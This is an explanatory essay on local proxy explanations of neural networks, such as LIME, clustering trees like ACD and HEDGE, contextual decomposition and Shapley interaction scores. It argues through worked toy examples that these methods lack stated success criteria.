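# Clustering trees and other local proxy explanations of neural networks, and how to evaluate them without a stated success criterion

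## What a local proxy is and what it means to lack a success criterion

A local proxy is a simple model that stands in for a trained neural network at or near one input. Researchers in explainable AI build proxies because the networks are too large to interpret directly. Some proxies are short lists of words or image patches with weights. Others are clustering trees, which arrange parts of the input, or neurons inside the network, in a hierarchy according to how they contribute to the prediction. A success criterion is a statement, made in advance, of what a proxy has to get right, on which inputs, and by what measure. The people who build proxies often don't provide one. Without it, two proxies can disagree about the same prediction and nobody can tell which is wrong.

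### Explaining one prediction

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem of size with ResNet, an image classifier that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Printing them all would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it. Gilpin and colleagues separate the question of why a particular input leads to a particular output from the question of what information the network contains. Local proxies address the first question, and the particular input is called the instance.

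In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the instance relate to the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

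The list concerns one patient, whereas a global mimic imitates the network on every input it might receive. One way to build a global mimic, which researchers pursued actively in the 1990s, is to run the network on its training set and train a decision tree to reproduce the network's answers. Conventional trees can do this badly. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022), which proposes its own global mimic of part of a network, reports that a standard decision tree fitted to the internal features of VGG16, an image network, had 1,381 nodes and still misclassified 21% of test images.

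A local proxy avoids that problem by approximating the network only near a given input. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature may matter to the network overall but be irrelevant to a particular instance, or the other way round, so a proxy can be accurate near one input and wrong elsewhere. The drawback is that someone has to decide how far "near" extends. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both local and global explanations as low-complexity models that agree closely with the network on a suitable region of inputs. The paper fits logical rules to networks trained on people's recipe preferences, and its local and global explanations differ only in the region they cover.

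### The general form of a proxy

Ribeiro and colleagues write the choice of a proxy as an optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the instance, and $G$ is a family of simple models $g$, such as linear models or decision trees. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs close to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the outputs of $g$ differ from those of $f$ on the weighted inputs. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$, for instance with the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The proxy is the $g$ with the lowest sum of loss and penalty.

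Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fills in this form with a sparse linear model. Take a sentence of twenty different words. LIME represents it as twenty switches, one per word, all of them on. It then generates variants, often thousands of them, by keeping a random selection of the words, runs the network on each variant and records the output. A variant at distance $D$ from the original gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally LIME looks for the linear model that minimises

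$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a variant and $z'$ is its pattern of switches. At most $K$ words may have non-zero weights, and the user sees those words with their weights.

For images, the switches are patches of similar pixels, and switching a patch off means painting it grey. Grey is then the reference value, the content that replaces a feature when a method "removes" it. Other methods use zeros or a padding token. The network needs a value for every pixel, so the method must replace the patch with something, and the output on the altered picture depends partly on how the network responds to grey.

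The variants and their weights make up LIME's neighbourhood. In general, a neighbourhood is a distribution of inputs around the instance, and the proxy is fitted or scored on inputs from that distribution. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that LIME's results depend on the neighbourhood, but that it is unclear what aspect of an explanation this setting is supposed to control. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 26.5% reported that they could not see how to choose a method's parameters.

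A linear proxy produces a number for any pattern of switches, so anyone can run it beside the network and compare the two. Gilpin and colleagues count this as an attraction of proxy models. The agreement between the two sets of outputs, on a stated neighbourhood, is the proxy's fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) expresses the lack of it as a loss,

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[(g(X) - f(X))^2\bigr]$$

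which is the average squared difference over inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$. That distribution need not be the one used for fitting. A proxy can therefore score well on LIME's random deletions and badly on, say, natural rewordings of the same sentence. The comparison is with the network and never with the truth, so a faithful proxy of a wrong prediction reproduces the mistake.

Better fitting cannot fix every failure. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation based on which patches are present or absent cannot express this, because sepia tone is a property of the whole picture. They also concede that a linear model may not be able to match a network that is highly non-linear even close to the instance. For example, a linear proxy gives the word "not" the same weight whether or not "good" follows it.

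### Clustering trees

Agglomerative clustering builds a hierarchy from the bottom up. It starts with each item in its own group, merges the two groups that most belong together by some measure, and repeats until one group remains. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) applies this to the features of a single input and calls the method agglomerative contextual decomposition. The paper introduces it with the phrase "not very good", which a sentiment network classes as negative. The outputs below are invented for illustration. Positive numbers mean positive sentiment, and a blank replaces each missing word.

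| Words present | Network output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not very | −1 |
| very good | 4 |
| not good | −2 |
| not very good | −3 |

The group score measures how much a set of words contributes. Here it is the network's output when only those words are present. The interaction of two groups is their score together minus the sum of their separate scores. Only neighbouring words may merge. The interaction of "not" and "very" is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, and that of "very" and "good" is 4 − (0 + 2) = 2. "Very" and "good" therefore merge first, and then "not" joins them, which gives the tree [not [very good]].

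The leaves of the tree are single words. Each node above them is a group of words with its own score, and lower groups were formed earlier. "Good" scores 2, "very good" scores 4, and "not very good" scores −3. A reader would naturally conclude that "very" strengthens "good" and "not" reverses "very good". Singh and colleagues describe their own version this way.

A decision tree routes an input through a series of tests to an answer, whereas the tree above contains no tests and gives no answer for a new input. Each of its five nodes has a number, but none of the nodes stands for "not good". The fidelity loss cannot be computed until somebody adds a rule for turning node scores into predictions. The terminology in the literature is confusing because *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses "decision tree" for a hierarchy built by repeated merging. *Visual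 Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) notes that this tree is meant to explain each prediction, not to classify.

### The criticism of Hada and colleagues

In a short review of local methods, Hada and colleagues call explanations of this kind "somewhat ad-hoc" because the methods involve multiple approximations and there is no clear criterion for what the proxy should explain. The two tree-building works they cite are by Singh and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

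A twenty-word sentence illustrates the approximations. Its words form about a million possible groups, of which 210 are unbroken phrases. A tree that merges two groups at a time shows 39. Each group's score may also be an estimate of what the group contributes inside the network. The merging procedure takes the best candidate at each step without going back, so an error in an early score can change every group above it.

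The complaint by Hada and colleagues about the lack of a clear criterion fits the work of Singh and colleagues better than that of Zhang and colleagues. Singh and colleagues remark that their merging algorithm requires only a way to score groups of features and would work for any predictive model, but the algorithm doesn't define what the scores should mean. Zhang and colleagues, who merge images according to which internal filters contribute to each prediction, optimise a stated objective and report how far the tree's outputs differ from the network's, so "no clear criterion" is too strong for them. Hada and colleagues also make the complaint at the end of a paragraph that begins with LIME, which has an explicit loss function.

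In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a loss function is not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features would be correct for LIME to highlight, so the algorithm itself defines the importance it is supposed to measure. On this view, a proxy can reach zero loss and still leave unclear what its weights mean. That seems right, but a high loss would at least count against a LIME proxy, while a bare tree of scores has no equivalent test.

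The lack of a stated success criterion extends beyond these few methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed new methods, while 11% formally defined an explainability objective. These percentages are rough because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions about each paper, and it agreed with the human readers in 88% of 25 spot checks. One defence of ad hoc methods is that deep learning also developed that way, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could guide their work by measurable gains in accuracy, and that explainability research has no comparable signal.

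### What a full criterion fixes

A full success criterion specifies five things before anyone builds the proxy: what quantity it explains, which inputs it covers, what counts as removal, how to measure error, and what the proxy will be used for.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and converts it to a probability. LIME can explain the probability, while Singh and colleagues divide up the logit. This choice affects how much credit a feature gets. In a two-class model with a single logit, a fall from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. A feature responsible for either fall gets the same credit on the logit scale, but on the probability scale it gets far more credit for the second.

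A local explanation may cover the instance alone, the instance with parts removed, or realistic inputs that resemble it. An explanation of the instance alone is compatible with anything the network does on an input that differs by one word. A criterion that involves removing features must specify the reference value that replaces a removed feature and what stays in place.

There are several reasonable ways to measure error, such as the squared difference in outputs or the share of inputs on which the proxy and the network choose the same class. Different measures can conflict. If a proxy's outputs are all too high by the same amount, its squared error is poor, but it may still rank every input correctly. The criterion also needs a threshold, because without one no error value would count as a failure.

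Which of these choices make sense depends on how the explanation will be used. Haufe and colleagues list several purposes, including checking a model for faults, discovering new associations in data, and finding out what to change in the world. They use a two-variable example to show why one explanation cannot serve them all. Suppose $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the target and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. The best linear model gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weights and recovers $y$ exactly. A proxy that reports those weights has perfect fidelity and helps a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, but it misleads a physician who concludes that $x_2$ carries information about the disease. Haufe and colleagues suggest that age could be such a variable in a model that uses blood pressure, because the model may need age only to correct for the normal baseline.

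### A tree with all five left open

Building a clustering tree requires none of these choices. The procedure produced a finished tree for "not very good" even though the table didn't specify whether the outputs were the raw score for "positive" or its margin over "negative", or whether the blank was a zero or a padding token. The example also included no claim about any other sentence, no measure of error, and no reader with a decision to make.

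Changing only the definition of removal produces another one. The scores above came from keeping one group and blanking the rest, a rule that Singh and colleagues call build-up. Another simple rule, occlusion, blanks the group and keeps the rest, and the score is the resulting drop in the output.

| Group | Build-up score | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −7 |
| very | 0 | −1 |
| good | 2 | −2 |
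| not very | −1 | −5 |
| very good | 4 | −2 |
| not very good | −3 | −3 |

With occlusion scores, the interaction between "not" and "very" is −5 − (−7 − 1) = 3, and the interaction between "very" and "good" is −2 − (−1 − 2) = 1. "Not" and "very" now merge first, which gives the tree [[not very] good]. The word "good" gets a negative score because blanking it raises the output from −3 to −1.

Both trees follow from the same eight outputs, and the arithmetic is correct in each. Build-up scores describe what a phrase would do by itself, while occlusion scores describe how much this prediction depends on the phrase in context. Someone who sees only one tree cannot tell from its shape which of these its scores describe. A scoring function that returned random numbers would also produce a complete tree with a number at every node.

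## Scoring groups of input features for one prediction

A clustering tree needs a score for every group of features it might include, and researchers have proposed several ways to compute one. Build-up and occlusion, which produced the two trees for "not very good", alter the input and rerun the network. Contextual decomposition leaves the input unchanged and divides the network's internal activity between the group and everything else. The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, averages over many partly deleted inputs.

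### Removing a group or keeping only the group

Let $N$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all others take their reference value. The two simplest scores are

$$\text{occlusion}(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S), \qquad \text{build-up}(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing)$$

Each takes two runs of the network.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call these the full effect and the pure effect. They show how much the two can differ, using a sentiment network's output for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative build-up score because by itself it makes the output slightly more negative. Its occlusion score is positive because it helps to reverse "bad" in the sentence, so deleting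 it makes the output more negative.

Both scores depend on the reference value. Instead of using a fixed value, a researcher can replace the removed features with values drawn from the data, either at random or to fit the remaining features. Fitted values keep the altered inputs realistic, but they let correlated features substitute for one another. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem with four features, one of which was pure noise. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the noise feature received as high a build-up score as the others.

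### A function with four inputs

A small example shows what the scores do with two common relations between features. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \bigl[x_3 + x_4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - 1)\bigr]$$

at the instance where all four inputs are 1, with 0 as the reference value. The ReLU term at the front is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. The bracket is 1 if at least one of $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. The output at the instance is therefore 2, and the output for a blank input is 0.

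| Group | Build-up | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | +1 | −1 |
| Interaction of $x_3$ and $x_4$ | −1 | +1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the function equals $x_1x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - x_3x_4$, and all the scores follow from it. Build-up adds the terms whose variables are all in the group, while occlusion adds every term that has at least one variable in the group. Thus $x_1$ has a build-up score of 0, because it never appears without $x_2$, and an occlusion score of 1, because removing it removes the term $x_1x_2$.

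If the tree first joins the pair with the highest interaction, it starts with $x_1$ and $x_2$ under build-up, and with $x_3$ and $x_4$ under occlusion. Pairs with one input from each half of the function have an interaction of 0 under both scores. Checking that the scores add up to the output would not show which score is right, because the four single-input scores sum to 2 in both columns.

The reversal has a simple cause. For two groups $A$ and $B$, the definitions give

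$$I_{\text{build-up}} = v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

$$I_{\text{occlusion}} = -\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus A) - v(N \setminus B) + v(N \setminus (A \cup B))\bigr]$$

Both lines contain the same four-part comparison, which measures how much the effect of $A$ changes when $B$ is present. Build-up makes the comparison with all other features blank, while occlusion makes it with all other features in place and puts a minus sign in front. Removing $x_1$ already destroys the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so removing $x_2$ as well causes no further loss, and the loss for the pair is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Removing either $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone causes no loss, because the other can replace it, so the loss for that pair is larger than the sum. A tree built on occlusion interactions therefore groups substitutes, while a tree built on build-up interactions groups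 features that depend on each other for their effect.

In this function the comparison is +1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and −1 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, whatever the other inputs are. The disagreement comes entirely from the minus sign, and it would disappear under the definition used by Fumagalli and colleagues, which takes the interaction in the full context without that sign. "Not very good" is a harder case because the network combines "very" and "good" differently depending on whether "not" is there. The comparison for the two words is 2 when "not" is blank and −1 when it is present.

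### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition runs the network on the original input and tracks how much of each activation comes from the group. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) devised it in *Beyond Word Importance* for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state. To score a phrase, the method writes every state as $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the phrase's own contribution and $\gamma$ is everything that involves the rest of the sentence. When the LSTM multiplies signals together, any term that mixes the phrase with other words goes to $\gamma$. The phrase's score is the part of the final output that comes from $\beta$.

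The motivating example for contextual decomposition is the fragment "used to be my favorite". The word-level methods it was compared with scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, because the fragment as a whole is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

Singh and colleagues extended the method to image networks. At the input, $\beta_0$ holds the group's values with zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma_0$ holds the rest. Each layer then has its own rule for producing a new $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which must always sum to the layer's true activation. A linear or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, the bias. The weights apply to each part separately, which gives $a = W\beta_{i-1}$ for the group and $c = W\gamma_{i-1}$ for the rest. The bias then goes to the two parts in proportion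 to their size:

$$\beta_i = a + \frac{|a|}{|a| + |c|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = c + \frac{|c|}{|a| + |c|}\, b$$

At a ReLU, the group receives what its own part would produce alone, and $\gamma$ takes the remainder:

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

A max-pooling layer keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations. The rule copies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the position with the largest activation in the ordinary run. Suppose one position has an activation of 5, of which 1 comes from the group, and its neighbour has an activation of 4, all from the group. The group receives 1, although it would have produced 4 by itself. Scoring one group takes about as much computation as one run of the network.

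The bias and ReLU rules are replacements for earlier ones. Murdoch and colleagues had kept the bias as a separate term, and they handled non-linear functions by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive. For a function $\sigma$ with two parts, the group's share was

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\bigr]$$

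Singh and colleagues first applied these rules to image networks and found that the rules worked poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Splitting the bias made the heat maps less noisy. The new ReLU rule kept scores from becoming very large in parts of the picture that the researchers judged irrelevant to the answer. Neither change made much difference on their smaller networks for sentiment and handwritten digits.

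The evidence for the new rules is thus how a few heat maps look. A network might rely on the background of a photograph, and a rule chosen because it lowers the background's scores would hide this. The new ReLU rule can also discard a group's negative effect. Suppose that $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 3$ at some unit, so that the group lowers the activation from 3 to 2. The averaging rule gives the group −0.5, and the newer rule gives it 0. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, describe adjustments of this kind as heuristic, though they keep the proportional bias split in their own version for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

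Applied to the four-input function, the newer rules give every single input the same score. For $x_1$, the sum inside the ReLU receives 1 from the group, 1 from $x_2$ and a bias of −1. Half the bias goes to each part, which leaves $\beta = 0.5$, and the ReLU passes this on. For $x_3$, the linear term contributes 1 and the ReLU subtracts 0.5, which again leaves 0.5. Each pair scores 1. The interactions are

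$$1 - (0.5 + 0.5) = 0$$

for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and they are also 0 for every other pair. The tree has no reason to merge any two inputs before any others. Contextual decomposition has already divided each joint effect equally between the inputs involved, so nothing remains for the interaction to pick up. The averaging rule of Murdoch and colleagues gives the same result here.

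A contextual decomposition score is the share of the output that a particular set of rules assigns to the group, and this share can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. The bracket in the four-input function always equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_3 - x_4)$, so a network that computes it this way gives the same output on every input. But the rules now give $x_3$ and $x_4$ a score of 0, both separately and together, because their parts are negative when they reach the ReLU. The final bias of 1 goes to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which score 1 each and 2 together. Build-up and occlusion scores don't change, because they depend only on outputs.

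Transformers require more choices. Their attention layers weight how much each word draws on the others, using a function called softmax to make the weights sum to 1. Hsu and colleagues pass the group's part through the softmax by itself and assign the remainder to $\gamma$. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) also worked with transformers but chose not to decompose the softmax.

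### The Shapley interaction index

Build-up and occlusion each make the four-part comparison in a single context. The Shapley interaction index makes it in every context and takes a weighted average. Suppose the input consists of $n$ groups, including $A$ and $B$, and let $R$ be the set of the others. The index is

$$\phi(A, B) = \sum_{T \subseteq R} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup A \cup B) - v(T \cup A) - v(T \cup B) + v(T)\bigr]$$

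where $T$ runs over all the subsets of the other groups that might be present. The weights give each size of context the same total influence. The related Banzhaf index gives every subset the same weight instead. A positive value means that, on average, each of the two groups has a larger effect when the other is there.

For the four-input function, the index is +1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and −1 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, because the comparison is the same in every context. A tree that joins the highest-scoring pair would start as it does with build-up. For "not very good", each pair of words has only two contexts, each with weight ½. The index for "very" and "good" is 0.5, the average of 2 without "not" and −1 with it, so it no longer shows that the two words reinforce each other in the first context and weaken each other in the second. The index for "not" and "very" is −1.5, the average of 0 and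 −3.

The number of contexts doubles with every additional feature. Computing the index exactly for two words in a twenty-word sentence, with each word as its own group, takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) runs of the network. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) need far fewer runs in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. Their method, HEDGE, builds a tree by splitting a text into ever shorter spans. They assume that a span interacts mainly with its neighbours, so they restrict $T$ to spans from among $m$ neighbours of $A$ and $B$, and set $m = 2$. This leaves four possible contexts, which take sixteen runs.

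HEDGE replaces missing words with a padding token. In the formula as written, words beyond the neighbours are missing in every term, so the approximation treats distant context much as build-up does. If a "not" at the start of a long sentence changes how two words at the end combine, the approximate index won't reflect that change.

Chen and colleagues use the index only to decide where to split. The number that a reader sees at each node is a separate quantity,

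$$\psi(S) = f_{\hat y}(S) - \max_{y' \neq \hat y} f_{y'}(S)$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the network predicts for the whole text, and $f_y(S)$ is its output for class $y$ when it receives only the span $S$. This is close to a build-up score. It measures how strongly the span alone favours the predicted class over its nearest rival.

The two quantities should be kept apart because a group's interaction can have the opposite sign from its contribution, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) show in *How does this interaction affect me?* "Bad" and "awful" each make a review more negative, but their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. A display that coloured the pair by its interaction would show "bad, awful" as positive. Tsang and colleagues score a group's contribution by build-up. To find which features interact, they square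 the four-part comparison and average it over two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them blank. Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, but the score no longer separates features that need each other from features that can replace each other. In the four-input function, the pair $x_1, x_2$ and the pair $x_3, x_4$ both score 1.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), which deals with networks that combine several kinds of input, uses two scores for this reason. It measures synergy with the Shapley interaction index and redundancy with a score that is high when at least one feature is strong evidence by itself and the pair provides little more evidence than the stronger feature alone. By that description, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are clearly redundant.

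Newer estimators reduce the need for a neighbour assumption. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) run the network on a sample of partly deleted inputs and train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs from the pattern of deletions. They can then calculate the trees' interactions exactly and quickly. A further step estimates what the trees got wrong, but its sampling error grows steeply with the number of features and the size of the groups, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, the method had lower error than the best earlier estimators, and it explained one prediction of an image-and-text network using 2,048 runs of the network. The errors are distances from the exact index, so the results show that researchers can now approximate the index well, but not whether it is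 the right quantity to use in a clustering tree.

One member of the Shapley family, the Faithful Shapley Interaction, has a stated success criterion. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes its scores as forming the proxy with the lowest Shapley-weighted squared error over all deletion patterns, among proxies that use only groups up to a chosen size. For the four-input function and groups of up to two, that proxy is the polynomial $x_1x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - x_3x_4$, which has no error. The interactions are again +1 and −1, but here their signs follow from minimizing the squared error.

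*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) deals with images, which have far more features than sentences. It uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output, to find interacting pixels. This amounts to the four-part comparison for very small changes. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are almost always zero. For example, the four-input function has a zero Hessian where all four inputs are 1, so this test would miss every interaction. *H-Sets* therefore smooths the ReLUs before differentiating. It scores the resulting groups separately, by following the gradient from a reference image to the instance and taking absolute values. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a patch counts against the predicted class.

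### Whether a score should depend on context

Jin and colleagues object that each phrase in a tree needs a score that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. The score of "very interesting", for example, should stay the same if only the words around it change. A tree is supposed to show what changes when two phrases combine, and they argue that measuring this requires first knowing what each phrase contributes independently of the other.

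Contextual decomposition fails this requirement, even though it is meant to isolate the phrase's own contribution. The original averaging rule contains the term $\sigma(\beta + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ comes from the other words. The ReLU rule of Singh and colleagues removes that dependence, but their way of splitting the bias brings it back, because the phrase's share depends on the size of $\gamma$. Occlusion also depends on the context, but it is not meant to isolate the phrase.

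The remedy is to average over contexts. Jin and colleagues replace the $N$ words around a phrase $p$ with words sampled from a language model, and measure how much the output changes when they then mask the phrase:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the network's score, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is the sampled context, $x_{-\delta}$ is the part of the sentence that stays fixed, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is masked. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", they try different words before and after "very", mask "very" each time and average the changes in score. They sample the context from a language model because most longer phrases are too rare in the training data to supply enough real contexts. Their experiments used 20 samples and replaced 10 words. Sampling and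 occlusion (SOC) applies the formula to the network's output. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea at each non-linear function inside the network.

They compared phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases in a collection of film reviews. The table shows the correlations for an LSTM and for BERT, an early transformer.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
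| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Phrase fed to the network alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition, original rules | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Contextual decomposition, newer rules | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Feeding the phrase to the network alone is a form of build-up, and it already satisfies the requirement of independence from context. It does as well as sampling on the LSTM but much worse on BERT, perhaps because an isolated phrase is an unusual input for a network trained on whole sentences. The drop from 0.47 to 0.19 under the newer rules is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' report that their changes made little difference for a sentiment LSTM. Jin and colleagues state the newer rule as $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ for activation functions in general, whereas Singh and colleagues give it for ReLUs, so the two groups may not have tested the same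 procedure.

The correlations show that averaged scores match people's ratings of phrases. Those ratings describe what a phrase usually means to a reader, which may differ from how the network treated it. If a network wrongly treats "a breath of fresh air" as negative, a score that accurately reflects this would lower the correlation. The test also favours methods that ignore the surrounding sentence, because each rating describes a phrase in general, not its role in one prediction.

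Chen and colleagues, by contrast, include neighbouring spans in their interaction score because the way two phrases combine depends on the words around them. Both approaches are reasonable, but for different purposes. Someone asking why a network classed one review as negative needs the effect of "good" in that review, even if it is the reverse of the usual effect, while finding out what the network has learned about "good" requires an average across contexts. Jin and colleagues accept that their approach explains a single prediction in terms of the network's general behaviour.

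Averaging also requires choosing a distribution of contexts, and for the four-input function this choice determines which pair the tree joins first. Suppose that each input outside the group is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and that a group's score is the average drop in output when its members go to 0. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score $p$, because each matters only when the other is 1. Inputs $x_3$ and $x_4$ each score $1 - p$, because each matters only when the other is 0. Each pair still scores 1, so the interaction is $1 - 2p$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $2p - 1$ for $x_3$ and $x_4$. These are the build-up values at $p = 0$ and the occlusion values at $p = 1$. At $p = ½$ both are 0, as in contextual decomposition.

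## Turning group scores into a clustering tree

A method that can score any group still needs a way to choose which groups to show. A twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible trees that join neighbouring groups two at a time. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), by Singh and colleagues, builds one of these trees by growing groups from single features. HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, starts with the whole text and splits it into smaller groups.

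### Growing groups from single features

ACD keeps a queue of candidate groups and works through it as follows:

1. Score every single feature by contextual decomposition and put it in the queue, highest score first.
2. Take the best groups off the queue and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent feature, in every possible way.
4. Put the extended groups in the queue, ranked by how much each one's score exceeds that of the group it grew from.
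5. Go back to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

Singh and colleagues call the quantity in step 4 the interaction score, and their pseudocode computes it in the same way. But it is not an interaction in the usual sense, because it doesn't subtract what the added feature contributes by itself. If $s$ is the group score and $I$ the interaction, then adding feature $j$ to group $A$ gives

$$s(A \cup \{j\}) - s(A) = s(\{j\}) + I(A, \{j\})$$

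A feature with a high score of its own can therefore join a group early without interacting with it. Suppose that in the phrase "very good fun", "very" scores 0, "good" 2, "fun" 3, "very good" 4 and "good fun" 5. The interaction of "very" and "good" is 2, and that of "good" and "fun" is 0. ACD takes "fun" off the queue first and then adds "good fun" with a gain of 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round, "good" and "good fun" tie for the highest gain and both enter the tree, before "very good" has become a candidate. Someone who reads the earliest groups as the strongest interactions would therefore pick "good fun" instead of "very good".

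Step 2 is ambiguous. In the paper's text, ACD selects every group "within k% of the highest-scoring group", with $k$ set to 95 for images and 90 for text. The pseudocode instead takes a top percentile of the queue. If the best score is 10 and $k$ is 90, the text could mean all groups above 1 or all groups above 9, whereas a percentile rule would take the top tenth of the queue whatever the scores are. The percentile rule is probably intended, because a cut-off at 90% of the best score would select nothing when the best remaining gain is negative. For example, if the best gain is −7, the cut-off is −6.3, and no group reaches it.

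The pseudocode also lacks a rule for overlapping groups. After "very good" has entered the tree for "not very good", the word "very" is still in the queue, and extending it to the left produces "not very". The groups "not very" and "very good" share a word, but neither contains the other, so they cannot both belong to one tree. An implementation has to add a rule, such as treating each group as a single unit once it enters the tree.

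With that rule and the build-up scores for "not very good", ACD produces [not [very good]]. Those scores measure positive sentiment, but the network classes the phrase as negative. If the network has a single logit, the scores for "negative" are the same numbers with the signs reversed. "Not" now has the highest score, 1. It grows into "not very" with a gain of 0, and "good" joins last with a gain of 2. The tree is [[not very] good], which doesn't contain the group "very good". True interactions would give the same tree, because the interaction of "very" and "good" is now −2, while that of "not" and "very" is still 0. Singh and colleagues note that ACD's hierarchies are specific to a class. Between opposite classes, the groups change as well as their colours, because ACD always chooses the largest signed number.

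For photographs, ACD starts from 14-by-14 superpixels, blocks of pixels that it treats as single features to save computation, so the tree can't show boundaries inside a block. ACD also adds any pixels that a patch surrounds to that patch, regardless of their scores. With text, it stops once it has selected every word, but with images it stops after a preset number of rounds and then merges the remaining groups one by one. A merge near the top of an image tree may therefore have a gain of zero or less, which the shape of the tree doesn't show.

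### Splitting the whole text

HEDGE begins with the whole text as one span. At each step, it estimates the Shapley interaction between the two parts that each possible cut of a current span would create, and makes the cut where this value is lowest. After $n - 1$ cuts, each of the $n$ words is its own span, and the sequence of cuts defines the tree.

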